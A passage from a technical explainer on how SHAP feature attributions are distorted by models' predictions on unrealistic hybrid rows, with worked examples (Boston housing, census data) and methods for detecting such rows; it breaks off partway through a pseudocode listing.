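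The fitting method determines which of these models the analyst gets. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large squared coefficients. With a very light penalty on the original columns, it would produce coefficients of 8.4 and 4.2, which give attributions of 16.8 and 4.2. If the analyst first standardised the columns, as many people do, each feature would get an attribution of 10.5. This routine change of units would alter the explanation but leave the predictions practically the same.

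Zhao and colleagues favour equal attributions here because the two features carry the same information. Defenders of marginal SHAP would not accept that as a reason. But if the goal is to learn about prices, it's hard to see why the attributions should depend on which of these formulas the software happened to return.

### Simulations with trained models

The spline and currency examples use hand-written models. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, trained models on simulated data, so they knew the true relationship and could compare it with the models' predictions where there was no training data.

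Hooker and colleagues studied permutation importance, an older method that scores each feature over a whole dataset. It shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error increases. Like SHAP, it runs the model on rows that combine values from different real rows, though SHAP mixes features in many more combinations. Hooker and colleagues note that some implementations of Shapley values do the same and can mislead in similar ways.

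Their data had ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an outcome with a small amount of random noise:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}$$

All the features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation the researchers controlled. For a linear function of features with equal spread, permutation importance depends only on the size of each coefficient, regardless of how the features are correlated. The true ranking therefore has the first five features tied, below $x_9$ and $x_{10}$.

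Hooker and colleagues drew 2,000 rows and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression, then repeated this 50 times. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, all three models produced the true ranking. When the correlation was 0.9, the linear regression still produced it, but the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient.

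A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but a second feature, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Close to the data, the forest mostly ignored $x_2$. The corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$ contained almost no rows, so the leaves that covered it took their values from rows elsewhere. In some trees these rows had high values of both features, and in others they had low values of both. The forest averaged these trees, so its predictions in the corner depended on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many rows into such corners, which makes an irrelevant feature look important.

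Hooker and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on this kind of data and found that their predictions varied far more in the empty corners than near the data. These fluctuations inflate permutation importance because a fluctuation in either direction increases the error. SHAP keeps the sign of each change, so the same fluctuations could raise or lower an attribution.

In a variant of the experiment with 100 to 5,000 rows, larger samples removed the inflation when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. This makes sense because a larger sample puts some real rows into the corners when the correlation is moderate, but leaves them almost empty when it is very strong.

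Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test with different software and confirmed only part of it. Their forest again exaggerated the importance of the correlated pair, but their neural network did not. On new data, the network's average squared error was about 0.01, which equals the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear function almost perfectly. It evidently also followed that function closely in the gaps, where it had no data. The forest was less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 against the network's 0.99. How much a neural network distorts the ranking therefore seems to depend on how it is trained. Borgonovo and colleagues also report extreme SHAP attributions for a regression on Boston house prices.

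Real data are harder to interpret. Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals in an earlier version of the work, *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*. Temperature ranked high under permutation importance, but it ranked low when they shuffled its column and then trained a new forest, because accuracy fell only a little. Extrapolation may explain some of the gap, but the new forest could also have recovered much of the lost information from related columns. The two explanations are difficult to separate without knowing the true relationship.

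The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training can produce misleading behaviour where the model has no data, at least in random forests. They are indirect evidence about SHAP and don't measure how large its errors would be.

### Why test accuracy cannot settle the matter

People usually choose between models by comparing their errors on held-out data, which are rows not used in training. These rows come from the same source as the training rows, so they leave the same regions empty. Even a test set of a million rows would contain no case with $X_1=-3$ and $X_2=1$, and the formula and the tree would make the same error on every row. Cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data, has the same limitation.

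*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes the general case. If a model equals the true function everywhere in the data, its training and test errors are both zero. But its Shapley values can still be drastically different from the true function's if the two functions differ outside the data.

High accuracy is also a poor guide to how a model will extrapolate. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, TabPFN with 102 training rows had a median $R^2$ of 0.999 on ordinary held-out rows, but 0.76 on the rows with the highest answers. Sixteen times as much data raised its share of exactly correct answers by 22.5 percentage points on the ordinary rows, but by only 0.4 points on the rows with the highest answers, a gain indistinguishable from zero.

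In principle, one could collect outcomes for rare hybrids and see which model predicts them better, but impossible hybrids have no outcomes to collect. Each of the spline's attributions correctly describes the model it came from, including that model's predictions for impossible rows. But the data give no reason to prefer +4.40 to −2.55 when judging whether $X_2=0$ raises or lowers the outcome.

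## How off-data predictions become extreme attributions

We can use the Shapley formula to calculate how much of an error in one coalition value ends up in each attribution.

### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose the value of coalition $S$ is too high by $e$ and all other values are correct. Impossible rows have no correct prediction, so for them $e$ can be the difference between two models that fit the data equally well.

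In the random orders of arrival behind each attribution, the wrong value only matters if all the members of $S$ arrive before any other feature. With $d$ features, the probability of this is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. In such an order, the last member of $S$ to arrive raises the value by $e$ too much, and the next feature lowers it by the same amount. Every member of $S$ is equally likely to arrive last, and every outside feature is equally likely to come next. The attributions therefore change as follows:

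$$i\in S:\quad +\frac{e}{|S|\binom{d}{|S|}}=+e\,\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}$$

$$i\notin S:\quad -\frac{e}{(d-|S|)\binom{d}{|S|}}=-e\,\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}$$

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) lists the same weights in a general analysis of methods that explain predictions by removing features.

The attributions of features in $S$ rise by a total of $e/\binom{d}{|S|}$ and those of features outside $S$ fall by the same amount in total, so the sum of all attributions stays the same however large $e$ is.

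We can apply the formula to Mase and colleagues' table of three yes/no features, which lacks only the combination (1, 1, 0). Their model returns 1 for this combination and 0 for all others. For the row (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the coalition of the first two features has a value of 1, and every other coalition has a value of 0. The first two features therefore get +1/6 each and the third gets −1/3, although the model returns 0 on all real data.

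With more features, the effect depends heavily on the size of the coalition. The next table shows the effect of an error of −1000 in a single coalition's value when there are 13 features.

| Features in the coalition | Change for each feature inside | Change for each feature outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −76.9 | +6.4 |
| 2 | −6.4 | +1.2 |
| 6 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| 11 | −1.2 | +6.4 |
| 12 | −6.4 | +76.9 |

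An error in the prediction for a coalition of 12 features raises the attribution of the one feature left out by about 77. The same error in a coalition of six hardly changes any attribution, because there are 1,716 coalitions of that size and each has a tiny weight.

These figures assume that the coalition's average is wrong by the full 1000. If only one of $n$ background rows produces a bad hybrid, the average is wrong by $1/n$ of that hybrid's error. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that marginal attributions are the average of the attributions computed with each background row as the single baseline. The error in the attributions is therefore also divided by $n$, and with 100 background rows the gain of 77 shrinks to 0.77.

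### Errors that recur

One bad hybrid among thousands is usually harmless, but bad hybrids rarely occur alone. If a model extrapolates badly whenever feature A comes from the explained row and feature B comes from the background, the error recurs in every coalition that includes A and excludes B. A model with 13 features has 2,048 such coalitions.

Suppose the values of all these coalitions are too high by $e$. In half of all orders of arrival, A comes before B, and the value is too high by $e$ from when A arrives until B joins. This makes A's contribution too high by $e$ and B's too low by $e$. In the other half, B is already present when A arrives, so the error never occurs. On average, A's attribution rises by $e/2$, B's falls by $e/2$, and the other features' attributions don't change.

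A recurring error of −1000 lowers one attribution by 500 and raises another by 500, regardless of how many features the table has. If only a third of the background rows produce the error, both shifts are a third as large. Adding more background rows of the same kind doesn't reduce the shifts, because the share of hybrids with the error stays about the same.

Coalitions that keep B and leave out A can also have errors, which push the two attributions in the opposite direction. Errors of the same size and sign in both groups would cancel. This is why the attributions in the spline example depended on $c-h$, the difference between two off-data predictions.

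### A prediction of 10 with attributions of +260 and −250

A model with two features is enough to produce attributions far larger than the prediction:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5x_1(x_1-x_2)$$

In every real row of this example, $x_1=x_2$. The second term is then zero, so the model returns $x_1$. We explain the row (10, 10) with (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Features kept | Model input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
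| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (10, 0) | 510 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 10) | 0 |
| Both | (10, 10) | 10 |

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(510-0)+\tfrac12(10-0)=260$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(10-510)=-250$$

The attributions add up to 10, as they should. If the model had also returned $x_1$ for the impossible input (10, 0), its prediction there would have been 10 and the attributions would have been 10 and 0. The extra 500 in that one prediction adds 250 to the first feature's attribution and subtracts 250 from the second's.

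The coefficient 5 has no effect on any real prediction. If it were replaced with another number $k$, the model would fit the data just as well, but the attributions would be $10+50k$ and $-50k$. In practice, two such columns usually differ a little, and the fitted coefficient depends on those differences, including any noise in them. If $x_1=10$ and the columns differ by 0.1, the second term changes the prediction by 5, which may well be accurate. The hybrid (10, 0) applies the same slope to a gap 100 times as wide.

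A larger background helps, but the attributions can still be extreme. Suppose we use eleven real rows, from (0, 0) and (1, 1) up to (10, 10). Their average prediction is 5, so the attributions must now sum to 5. They are +167.5 and −162.5, because ten of the eleven background rows still produce impossible hybrids.

Analysts often create exact relationships like this by adding columns calculated from other columns. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of two independent features and a third that is their product, $X_3=X_1X_2$. They object that marginal SHAP runs the model on hybrid inputs that break this equation.

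A numerical version of their example is the model $-9X_1X_2+10X_3$, which equals $X_1X_2$ on every real row. For the row (2, 2, 4) and a baseline of zeros, the prediction is 4 and the attributions are −18, −18 and +40. The two original features are independent of each other, so the extreme attributions come entirely from the added column, $X_3$.

### House 63

Borgonovo and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on real data, the Boston housing table. It has 506 rows, 13 features and house values in thousands of dollars, with an average of about 22.5. They trained several models on 80% of the rows and kept the three that performed best:

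| Model | Test $R^2$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with pairwise interactions | 0.92 | 1.82 |
| Neural network with two layers of seven units | 0.85 | 2.70 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 2.4 |

The regression predicts best by both measures, but it also produced the extreme attributions. For house 63, with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax rate (TAX) an attribution of 448.

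If the background data have a typical average, the attributions for this house should sum to about 6.0 − 22.5, or −16.5, so the other twelve features must add up to roughly −465. Much of this may come from RAD, an index of access to major highways, whose attributions across the explained houses ranged from about −400 to just below 10. Borgonovo and colleagues don't say which house had the −400, so it may not be house 63.

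A Shapley value always lies between the feature's smallest and largest contribution to any coalition, as Lin and colleagues note. Since TAX's Shapley value is 448, adding TAX must have raised at least one coalition's average prediction by 448 or more. Two averages that far apart cannot both be within 224 of zero, so the model must have valued some hybrids at more than \$224,000 or less than −\$224,000.

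Borgonovo and colleagues plotted the predictions behind this explanation, and several were far outside the range of house values. One was −1000, or minus one million dollars. According to the table above for 13 features, one coalition with an average error of that size could add at most 77 to TAX's attribution. An attribution of 448 needs similar errors in many coalitions, which would occur if the model extrapolated badly over a pair of features.

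The interaction terms are the likely source. Thirteen features form 78 pairs, so the regression estimated about 90 coefficients from about 400 training rows. TAX and RAD also have a correlation of about 0.9 in this table, so real rows provide little evidence of how a house with a high TAX and a low RAD should differ from one where both are high.

### The same models under permutation importance

Borgonovo and colleagues also calculated permutation importance, measured by the increase in squared error. For the regression, the most important feature was ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, with an importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so replacing every prediction with the prediction for another random house would raise the squared error by no more than about 170. Shuffling ZN alone raised it by more than that, which is hard to explain without extreme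 off-data predictions.

They then converted each column to a normal distribution, predicted each feature from the others, and shuffled only the part that the others couldn't predict. This kept the new values close to what the rest of the row implied. The importance of ZN fell from about 220 to 0.72, and that of CRIM, the crime rate, fell from about 95 to 0.65. TAX and RAD became the most important features.

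Extrapolation probably doesn't account for the whole fall. Restricted shuffling measures only the information that a feature adds to the others, so a correlated feature scores lower even when the model is perfect. In the simulation that Borgonovo and colleagues took from Hooker and colleagues, the true importance of the correlated pair was five times lower with a correlation of 0.9 (0.033) than with no correlation (0.167). ZN's score fell about three hundredfold. A second restricted method, which replaces a feature with synthetic "knockoff" values that imitate its correlations, gave ZN a score of 54. Both methods indicate that 220 is inflated, but their own scores for ZN differ widely.

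Borgonovo and colleagues write in their summary that extrapolation had a low impact on the neural network, but in their detailed figures, the importance of RAD was about 300% higher under free shuffling than under their restricted method, and about 200% higher than with knockoffs. The summary may refer to the ranking of the features rather than the size of their importance, since RAD and TAX came first under all three methods, followed by the number of rooms (RM) and the share of lower-status residents (LSTAT).

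The random forest's scores changed much less. No SHAP value can be larger than the difference between a model's highest and lowest possible predictions, and a forest's predictions stay within the range of its training outcomes.

### Distortion that looks ordinary

Limiting the size of attributions does not make them right. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on the same housing table and explained its prediction for row 205. They chose this row because some of its hybrids would be far from any real data, but many other rows also have such hybrids.

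The model predicted 28.38 for row 205. The baseline was a row of column averages, for which the model predicted 13.43, about 9 below the average house value. SHAP therefore divided a gap of 14.95 among the features, although the prediction for row 205 was only about 6 above the average house value.

With this baseline, CRIM received the largest attribution. Mase and colleagues trace this to a hybrid unlike anything in the training data, for which the model predicted 14.17. That prediction is close to the baseline's 13.43 and far from the 28.38 for row 205, so CRIM appears to account for most of the difference. A plot of hybrid predictions makes the −1000 for house 63 obvious, but it would not single out 14.17, which is less than one standard deviation below the table's average.

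They compared this with cohort Shapley, their alternative, which averages predictions only over real rows similar to the one being explained. Cohort Shapley ranked RM, ZN and LSTAT highest and CRIM among the least important features.

The comparison cannot show how much of CRIM's attribution is due to extrapolation, because the two methods also define importance differently. For example, ZN got zero attribution with the baseline method because the model hardly uses it, but Cohort Shapley gave it a large attribution because areas with large lots tend to have low values of LSTAT, which the model does use. Mase and colleagues present the unreliable prediction as their best explanation for CRIM's rank, but did not test that explanation separately.

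They did, however, split the attributions for row 205 by whether the rows involved resembled a real one, and found that a substantial part came from unrealistic rows. By contrast, when they did the same analysis for a *Titanic* passenger, averaging over all passengers as baselines, unrealistic rows contributed little. Sex and ticket class would have stayed on top even if that part had gone to other features.

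Classifiers that return probabilities are especially likely to hide the problem. Their attributions can never be below −1 or above 1, so nothing like 448 can appear. Lin and colleagues prove a general limit for models whose predictions all lie between $-B$ and $B$. If two such models agree on all real rows, their values for a coalition can differ by at most

$$2B\,(1-Q)$$

where $Q$ is the share of that coalition's hybrids that lie within the data. For probabilities the limit is even tighter, at $1-Q$. If 40% of the hybrids are off-data, two models that agree on every real case can still give a coalition values that differ by 40 percentage points.

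Lin and colleagues simulated a classifier version of the two-currency example, with two logistic regressions that each used a different copy of a duplicated feature. The two models' marginal attributions could differ greatly. A user who saw only one explanation would not notice anything odd about the size of its attributions.

### When large attributions are correct

Large attributions that nearly cancel can also describe a model accurately. The formula for linear models in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) implies that a steep slope or an unusual feature value makes an attribution large even if every hybrid is realistic.

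Suppose the model is $100x_1-99x_2$ and its features are independent, each with an average of zero. For the row (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the attributions are +100 and −99. Because the features are independent, rows such as (1, 0) can be as common as any others, and training data would show whether the model predicts them well. The attributions correctly reflect two strong effects that almost cancel in this row.

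A prediction can be close to zero, or close to the average, for many harmless reasons, so an attribution that exceeds the prediction is not suspicious in itself. It is more informative to compare the attribution with the difference between the highest and lowest predictions for real rows. If the attribution is larger than this difference, the model's predictions for some hybrids must fall outside the range of its predictions for real rows.

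Even then, the model may be right about those hybrids. Suppose a formula calculates a company's profit as revenue minus costs. For a company with revenue 1,000 above the average and costs 990 above it, the attributions are +1,000 for revenue and −990 for costs. A hybrid with this company's revenue and average costs would have a profit 1,000 above the average. If revenue and costs move closely together, there may be no real company with a profit near that, which would put the hybrid well outside the data. The formula still gives the hybrid's profit correctly, because profit is revenue minus costs for any company. There is no similar reason to trust the regression when it predicts a price of −1000 for a house.

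## Checking whether SHAP's rows resemble real data

SHAP returns attributions but not the hybrid rows used to compute them, so you have to collect those rows before you can check them. Kernel SHAP and other explainers that run the model send it every hybrid row, so a small wrapper around the prediction function can save them. The wrapper doesn't work for interventional TreeSHAP, which never builds its hybrids as rows.

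We can also sample hybrids directly, which works for any model. With $d$ features, we pick a whole number from 1 to $d-1$ at random, keep that many randomly chosen features from the explained row, and take the rest from a random background row. Every coalition size is then equally likely, as in the Shapley formula. Rows saved from Kernel SHAP need reweighting because it samples some coalition sizes more than others. With 13 features, coalitions that keep or leave out exactly one feature make up about 35% of its sample but 17% of the Shapley weight on hybrids.

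### Why a correlation table is not enough

A correlation table takes seconds to produce, and a correlation of 0.99 between two features is a clear warning. But low correlations don't mean that hybrids will be realistic. In the census income data, a standard table of US adults from 1994, age and years of education have a correlation of only 0.03. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) reports that the correlation is 0.54 among people aged 20 or under. A hybrid can easily combine an age of 17 from the row being explained with a doctorate from the background row.

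The Boston housing table has a similar gap. Crime rate and the share of large lots have a correlation of only about −0.2. Each can be high, but Mase and colleagues point out that none of the 506 rows has high values of both. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two features follow a straight line, so it can easily miss a combination of values that never occurs. It also doesn't cover combinations of three features.

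Artificial rows can have the right correlations and still be impossible. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical features in the census data. The share of resulting rows that broke a physical limit was 72.9% when the noise ignored the correlations between features and 73.2% when it preserved them. Most of these rows had a negative capital gain or capital loss, because both are zero for many people and noise is as likely to lower a value as to raise it.

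### Counting broken rules

The most direct check is to list rules that every real row must obey, confirm that the real rows pass, and count the hybrids that fail. If any real rows fail, either a rule is wrong or the data contain errors.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, use three kinds of rule, which they take from database theory:

- A functional dependency means that one feature fixes another. In their loan example, age determines life stage (young, middle or older).
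- A domain constraint limits one feature given another. If the region is North America, the currency must be the US dollar, the Canadian dollar or the Mexican peso.
- A denial constraint forbids a combination. If three yes/no columns record gender, at most one of them can be "yes". SHAP easily breaks this rule when it treats the columns as separate features.

The usual summary is the violation rate, the share of rows that break at least one rule. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) adds the share of rules that at least one row breaks and the average share of rules that a row breaks.

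In the stroke model example, the only rule is that systolic pressure must exceed diastolic pressure. If 10 of 100 background patients have a diastolic pressure above patient A's systolic pressure of 102, then a tenth of the rows are impossible in any coalition that keeps A's systolic pressure and replaces the diastolic one. Two of the six coalitions that produce hybrids do this, so the violation rate across all six is 3.3%. The share of rules broken is 100% because the only rule fails at least once, so that measure is not much use here.

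Rules about a single column can't detect unrealistic rows either, because every value in marginal SHAP's hybrids comes from a real row. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives the example that stock levels can't be negative, a rule the hybrids never break. They can break its other example, that a patient's minimum blood pressure can't be above the maximum, because that rule compares two columns. When Burger shuffled the columns of real census records, none of the resulting rows broke a physical limit, but each of those limits concerned only one column.

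*Synthesis Without Training* (2026) notes that each of the 16 education labels in the census data corresponds to exactly one number in the years-of-education column. With the table's 14 features, about 38% of hybrids take these two values from different people. If a third of the background rows share the explained person's education level, two thirds of those hybrids break this rule, which is about a quarter of all hybrids.

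This check should count rows rather than distinct combinations. One generator of artificial census data produced 16 distinct pairs of label and number, as many as the real table, but 61% of its rows had the wrong number for their label.

Lee and colleagues applied their rules to SHAP. In a loan model with only age and life stage, 31.8% of Kernel SHAP's coalitions broke the rule linking the two features. That is close to the one third expected by chance, since two of the four coalitions take age and life stage from different rows, and with three equally common life stages, two thirds of random pairings would be wrong.

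They also tested nine larger datasets with three ways of sampling coalitions. In the five datasets that had only functional dependencies, 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one, depending on the sampling method. The rate rose to between 82% and 93% when they added dependencies recovered from the original database, such as features determined by an ID number that an analyst had since deleted. The violation rate grows with the number of rules, so rates are hard to compare between datasets.

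Some of those rules may also be accidental. The software accepts a rule if no row in the table contradicts it. In a table of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features, it found six rules, all of the form "these two features together determine a third". If nearly every applicant has a different combination of, say, loan amount and age, those two features will appear to determine every other feature. Lee and colleagues ask users to review the rules and acknowledge that false ones found in small tables would affect the explanations.

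Writing rules by hand avoids this problem but takes time. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language-model agents to search training data for rules that relate columns. The rules the agents suggest would need the same review.

Even a perfect list of rules identifies only impossible rows. A row describing a 34-year-old with a blood pressure of 168/64 breaks no rule, but a stroke model's training data may include no one similar.

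### Similarity to real rows

To catch such rows, we can ask whether each hybrid is close to any real row. Mase and colleagues call an artificial row $\tilde x$ realistic if at least one real row $x_i$ is similar to it on every feature:

$$|\tilde x_j-x_{ij}|\le\delta_j\quad\text{for every feature }j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the largest difference that still counts as similar for feature $j$. For categorical features, such as sex or ticket class, one can require an exact match. The realism rate of a set of rows is the share that pass.

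A realism rate means little by itself because it depends so heavily on $\delta_j$. If the tolerance is tiny, even new real rows will fail, and if it is as wide as the feature's range, everything passes. Mase and colleagues therefore held out 10%, 20% or 30% of the real rows and measured how many of them resembled a remaining row. They did this 100 times, for thresholds from 0.05 to 1. These are the results at 0.2, which appears to mean a fifth of each feature's spread:

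| Dataset | Features | Artificial rows that are realistic | Held-out real rows that are realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* passengers | 6 | 86% | 90–96% |
| Boston housing | 13 | About 13% | Over 90% |

A strict threshold can't explain the Boston result, since over 90% of unseen real rows pass at the same setting. On the *Titanic* data, the gap is only 4 to 10 percentage points.

However, SHAP's usual hybrid rows should be realistic more often than the 13% suggests. Mase and colleagues drew each feature independently from its own column, so an artificial Boston row could combine values from 13 different places. Marginal SHAP mixes only two rows and preserves the relationships among the values taken from each. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes independent draws as amplifying the problem of unrealistic inputs, although the analysts in that study rated the version of SHAP that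 uses them the clearest. Mase and colleagues rarely got unrealistic combinations when they mixed pairs of real *Titanic* passengers, but they don't report the equivalent figure for Boston.

Anyone repeating this check with SHAP's own hybrids should compare them with real rows that weren't used to make them. Some hybrids differ only slightly from the explained row, so leaving the source rows in the comparison would give them an advantage over held-out rows and make them look too realistic.

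The check can also pass impossible rows. Suppose the tolerance is 20 for systolic pressure and 14 for diastolic. The impossible hybrid with pressure 102/106 then counts as similar to a real patient of about the same age with 120/95. A smaller tolerance would catch it but would also reject more real patients.

Burger used a smoother measure, the distance from a row to its 15 nearest real neighbours. Burger set the threshold so that about 10% of real rows would exceed it, and 10.1% of other held-out rows did. The same check flagged 35.9% of the rows generated by LIME, another method that explains predictions by running the model on artificial inputs. LIME draws each feature separately, so this isn't an estimate for SHAP either, but the procedure would work the same way for SHAP's hybrids.

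### Distances with many features

Similarity becomes harder to judge as the number of features grows. A tolerance of a fifth of a feature's range in each direction covers about 40% of that range. If features were independent and evenly spread, a real row would match a given artificial row on all six *Titanic* features with probability $0.4^6\approx0.004$, so about four of the 1,045 passengers would match. With 13 features, the probability is about 0.000007, and we would expect none of the 506 houses to match.

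Nearly all held-out Boston rows pass, though by that calculation they should also fail, because the features depend on each other and the real rows therefore occupy a small part of the space. Still, Mase and colleagues note that some of the difference between Boston and the *Titanic* comes from the number of features.

A method that adds up differences over all features can also miss one bad mismatch among many ordinary differences. Suppose the $d$ features are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two random rows then has mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. Moving one value by three standard deviations adds about 9 to a squared distance. With three features, that is nearly twice the standard deviation of 4.9. With 100 features, the standard deviation is 28, so the same mismatch is easy to miss. Repeating the check on small groups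 of related features, such as the two blood pressures, helps reveal such mismatches.

### Which anomaly score to use

Many general-purpose methods score how unusual each row is, but they differ a lot in how well they detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on artificial data. One test broke the dependence between features by shuffling or reversing each value's position within its column. The values mostly stayed ordinary but their combinations became unusual, much like those in SHAP's hybrids.

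They measured how often a method ranks a broken row as more unusual than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Score on rows with broken dependence |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.849 |
| Neural network trained on this kind of broken row | 0.994 |

Isolation forests, a popular method, flag rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Each split uses one feature, which probably explains why they do badly on rows where each value is ordinary by itself. The neural network's training data came from the same generator as the test data, which makes its score less impressive. On four other kinds of artificial outlier, it scored between 0.75 and 0.81.

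Ding and colleagues then trained a larger network, OutFormer, on a mixture of all five kinds. It takes a table of normal rows and scores new ones without further training, which makes it convenient for checking hybrids. Across more than 1,500 real datasets, OutFormer did not significantly outperform nearest neighbours on the same ranking measure, but it did on a measure that emphasises how many of the top-ranked rows are true outliers. None of these tests used SHAP's hybrids, but for now nearest neighbours seem a sensible default and isolation forests a poor one.

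### Training a classifier to recognise hybrids

Instead of choosing a measure of similarity, we can train a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones. Zhao and colleagues do this with a method they take from earlier work by Slack and colleagues:

1. Draw coalitions in proportion to their Shapley weights. For each one, keep those features from a real row and fill in the rest.
2. Label the artificial rows 0 and the real rows 1, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a row is real.
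3. Flag any row with a score below 0.3.
4. Compare the scores of real and artificial rows using the total variation distance.

If $p(c)$ and $q(c)$ are the distributions of the score $c$ for real and artificial rows, this distance is

$$D=\frac12\int_0^1|p(c)-q(c)|\,dc$$

The distance $D$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. One can estimate it by drawing a histogram of each, adding up the absolute differences between matching bars, and halving the total. With equal numbers of real and artificial rows, the best possible rule based on the score would label a fraction $(1+D)/2$ of them correctly.

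Zhao and colleagues tested four ways of filling in features on the bicycle-rental and census income data:

| Values for absent features | Bicycles: flagged | Bicycles: $D$ | Census: flagged | Census: $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One background row per hybrid (marginal SHAP) | 53.8% | 0.578 | 44.8% | 0.524 |
| A single baseline row | 66.6% | 0.696 | 75.6% | 0.804 |
| Each feature drawn from its own column | 75.7% | 0.770 | 69.0% | 0.729 |
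| Each feature drawn uniformly from its possible values | 86.6% | 0.868 | 90.1% | 0.903 |

Marginal SHAP did best on both datasets. Some of its rows are unaltered background rows, about one in 11 for the bicycle dataset. If the classifier flagged none of those, it flagged about 59% of the true hybrids.

The table also supports the warning about the Boston figure, because drawing each feature from its own column raised the share of flagged rows by more than 20 percentage points on both datasets.

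These rates depend on how the classifier was trained. Zhao and colleagues trained one classifier for all four methods, using only real rows and uniform draws. That makes the four results comparable, but uniform draws are easy to recognise. Most people in the census data have no capital gains, for example, so a uniform draw from the possible amounts stands out. A classifier can do well on such rows without learning which values belong together. It may then miss marginal hybrids, whose individual values are all realistic. Zhao and colleagues consider the classifier valid for every method because uniform draws can produce any hybrid, but that doesn't guarantee that it learned to tell hybrids from real rows.

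The classifier could also flag too many rows. If the training data contained equal numbers of real rows and uniform draws, a score of 0.3 means that real rows are $0.3/0.7$, or 43%, as common at that point as uniform draws. Some real people with unusual values will score below 0.3. Zhao and colleagues plot the scores of held-out real rows, which overlap with those of the training rows, but don't report how many fall below 0.3. Flagging 44.8% of the census hybrids is strong evidence of a problem if 2% of held-out real rows fall below the threshold, but much weaker evidence if 30% do. A better procedure is to set the threshold so that a chosen share of held-out real rows, such as 5%, falls below it.

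A classifier trained on SHAP's own hybrids should be more sensitive, but there are a few traps:

- The hybrids should come from many explained rows. If they all come from one patient aged 34, the classifier can simply learn to recognise that age.
- The classifier has to be able to learn interactions between features. Over many explained rows, each column has the same distribution in the hybrids as in the real data, so a plain logistic regression has almost nothing to work with. Kapar and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier on artificial versions of eleven datasets, and carefully tuned boosted trees consistently did best.
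- Hybrids that share a source row should all go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may recognise the source row.

If the classifier can't tell the hybrids from real rows, the hybrids may be realistic or the classifier may be poor. Kapar and colleagues give the same warning about artificial data in general.

When the classifier can tell artificial rows from real ones, one can look for the features that made a row recognizable as artificial. Kapar and colleagues examined an artificial 17-year-old who had left school after seventh or eighth grade. The classifier gave this row a 3.6% probability of being real, which SHAP attributed mainly to the combination of age and education. Using SHAP to explain the classifier brings back the problems of dependent features, so it was sensible to confirm the result with a simple count, which showed that only 0.7% of 17-year-olds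 in the real data had that level of education.

### Where the data end

None of these checks can find the exact boundary between possible and impossible rows. Mase and colleagues (2023) say that no reliable method exists. The reason is that a combination missing from $n$ randomly chosen rows could still have a true frequency as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 506 Boston rows, that is one in 170. Even with the 32,561 census rows in Zhao and colleagues' training set, a missing combination could occur as often as once in every 11,000 people.

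A classifier score below 0.3 means only that a row looks more like the artificial training rows than the real ones, not that it has probability zero. So Zhao and colleagues' rates are better read as shares of unusual rows.

The share of rows flagged as unrealistic can depend heavily on the check used. In Burger's test, 0.2% of the LIME rows broke a physical limit, while the distance check flagged 35.9% of the same rows. Most of the flagged rows described people who were unusual but possible. A rate of unrealistic hybrids is informative only when reported with the rule or threshold used and the rate for held-out real rows. Even then, the rate describes the inputs and doesn't show whether the flagged rows change the attributions.

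## Checking whether unrealistic rows drive an explanation

Unrealistic rows do no harm if the model's predictions for them are sensible. For example, if a stroke model doesn't use diastolic pressure, it makes the same prediction for an impossible blood pressure of 102/106 as for a realistic 102/64, so the impossible value doesn't affect the attributions. To find out whether unrealistic rows matter, we have to check the model's predictions for them.

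### Recording the rows

Most of the checks below need a record of every row behind an explanation, with its coalition and its prediction. This procedure produces one:

```
x = explained row
repeat R times:
    b    = random background row
    row  = copy of b
    kept = empty set
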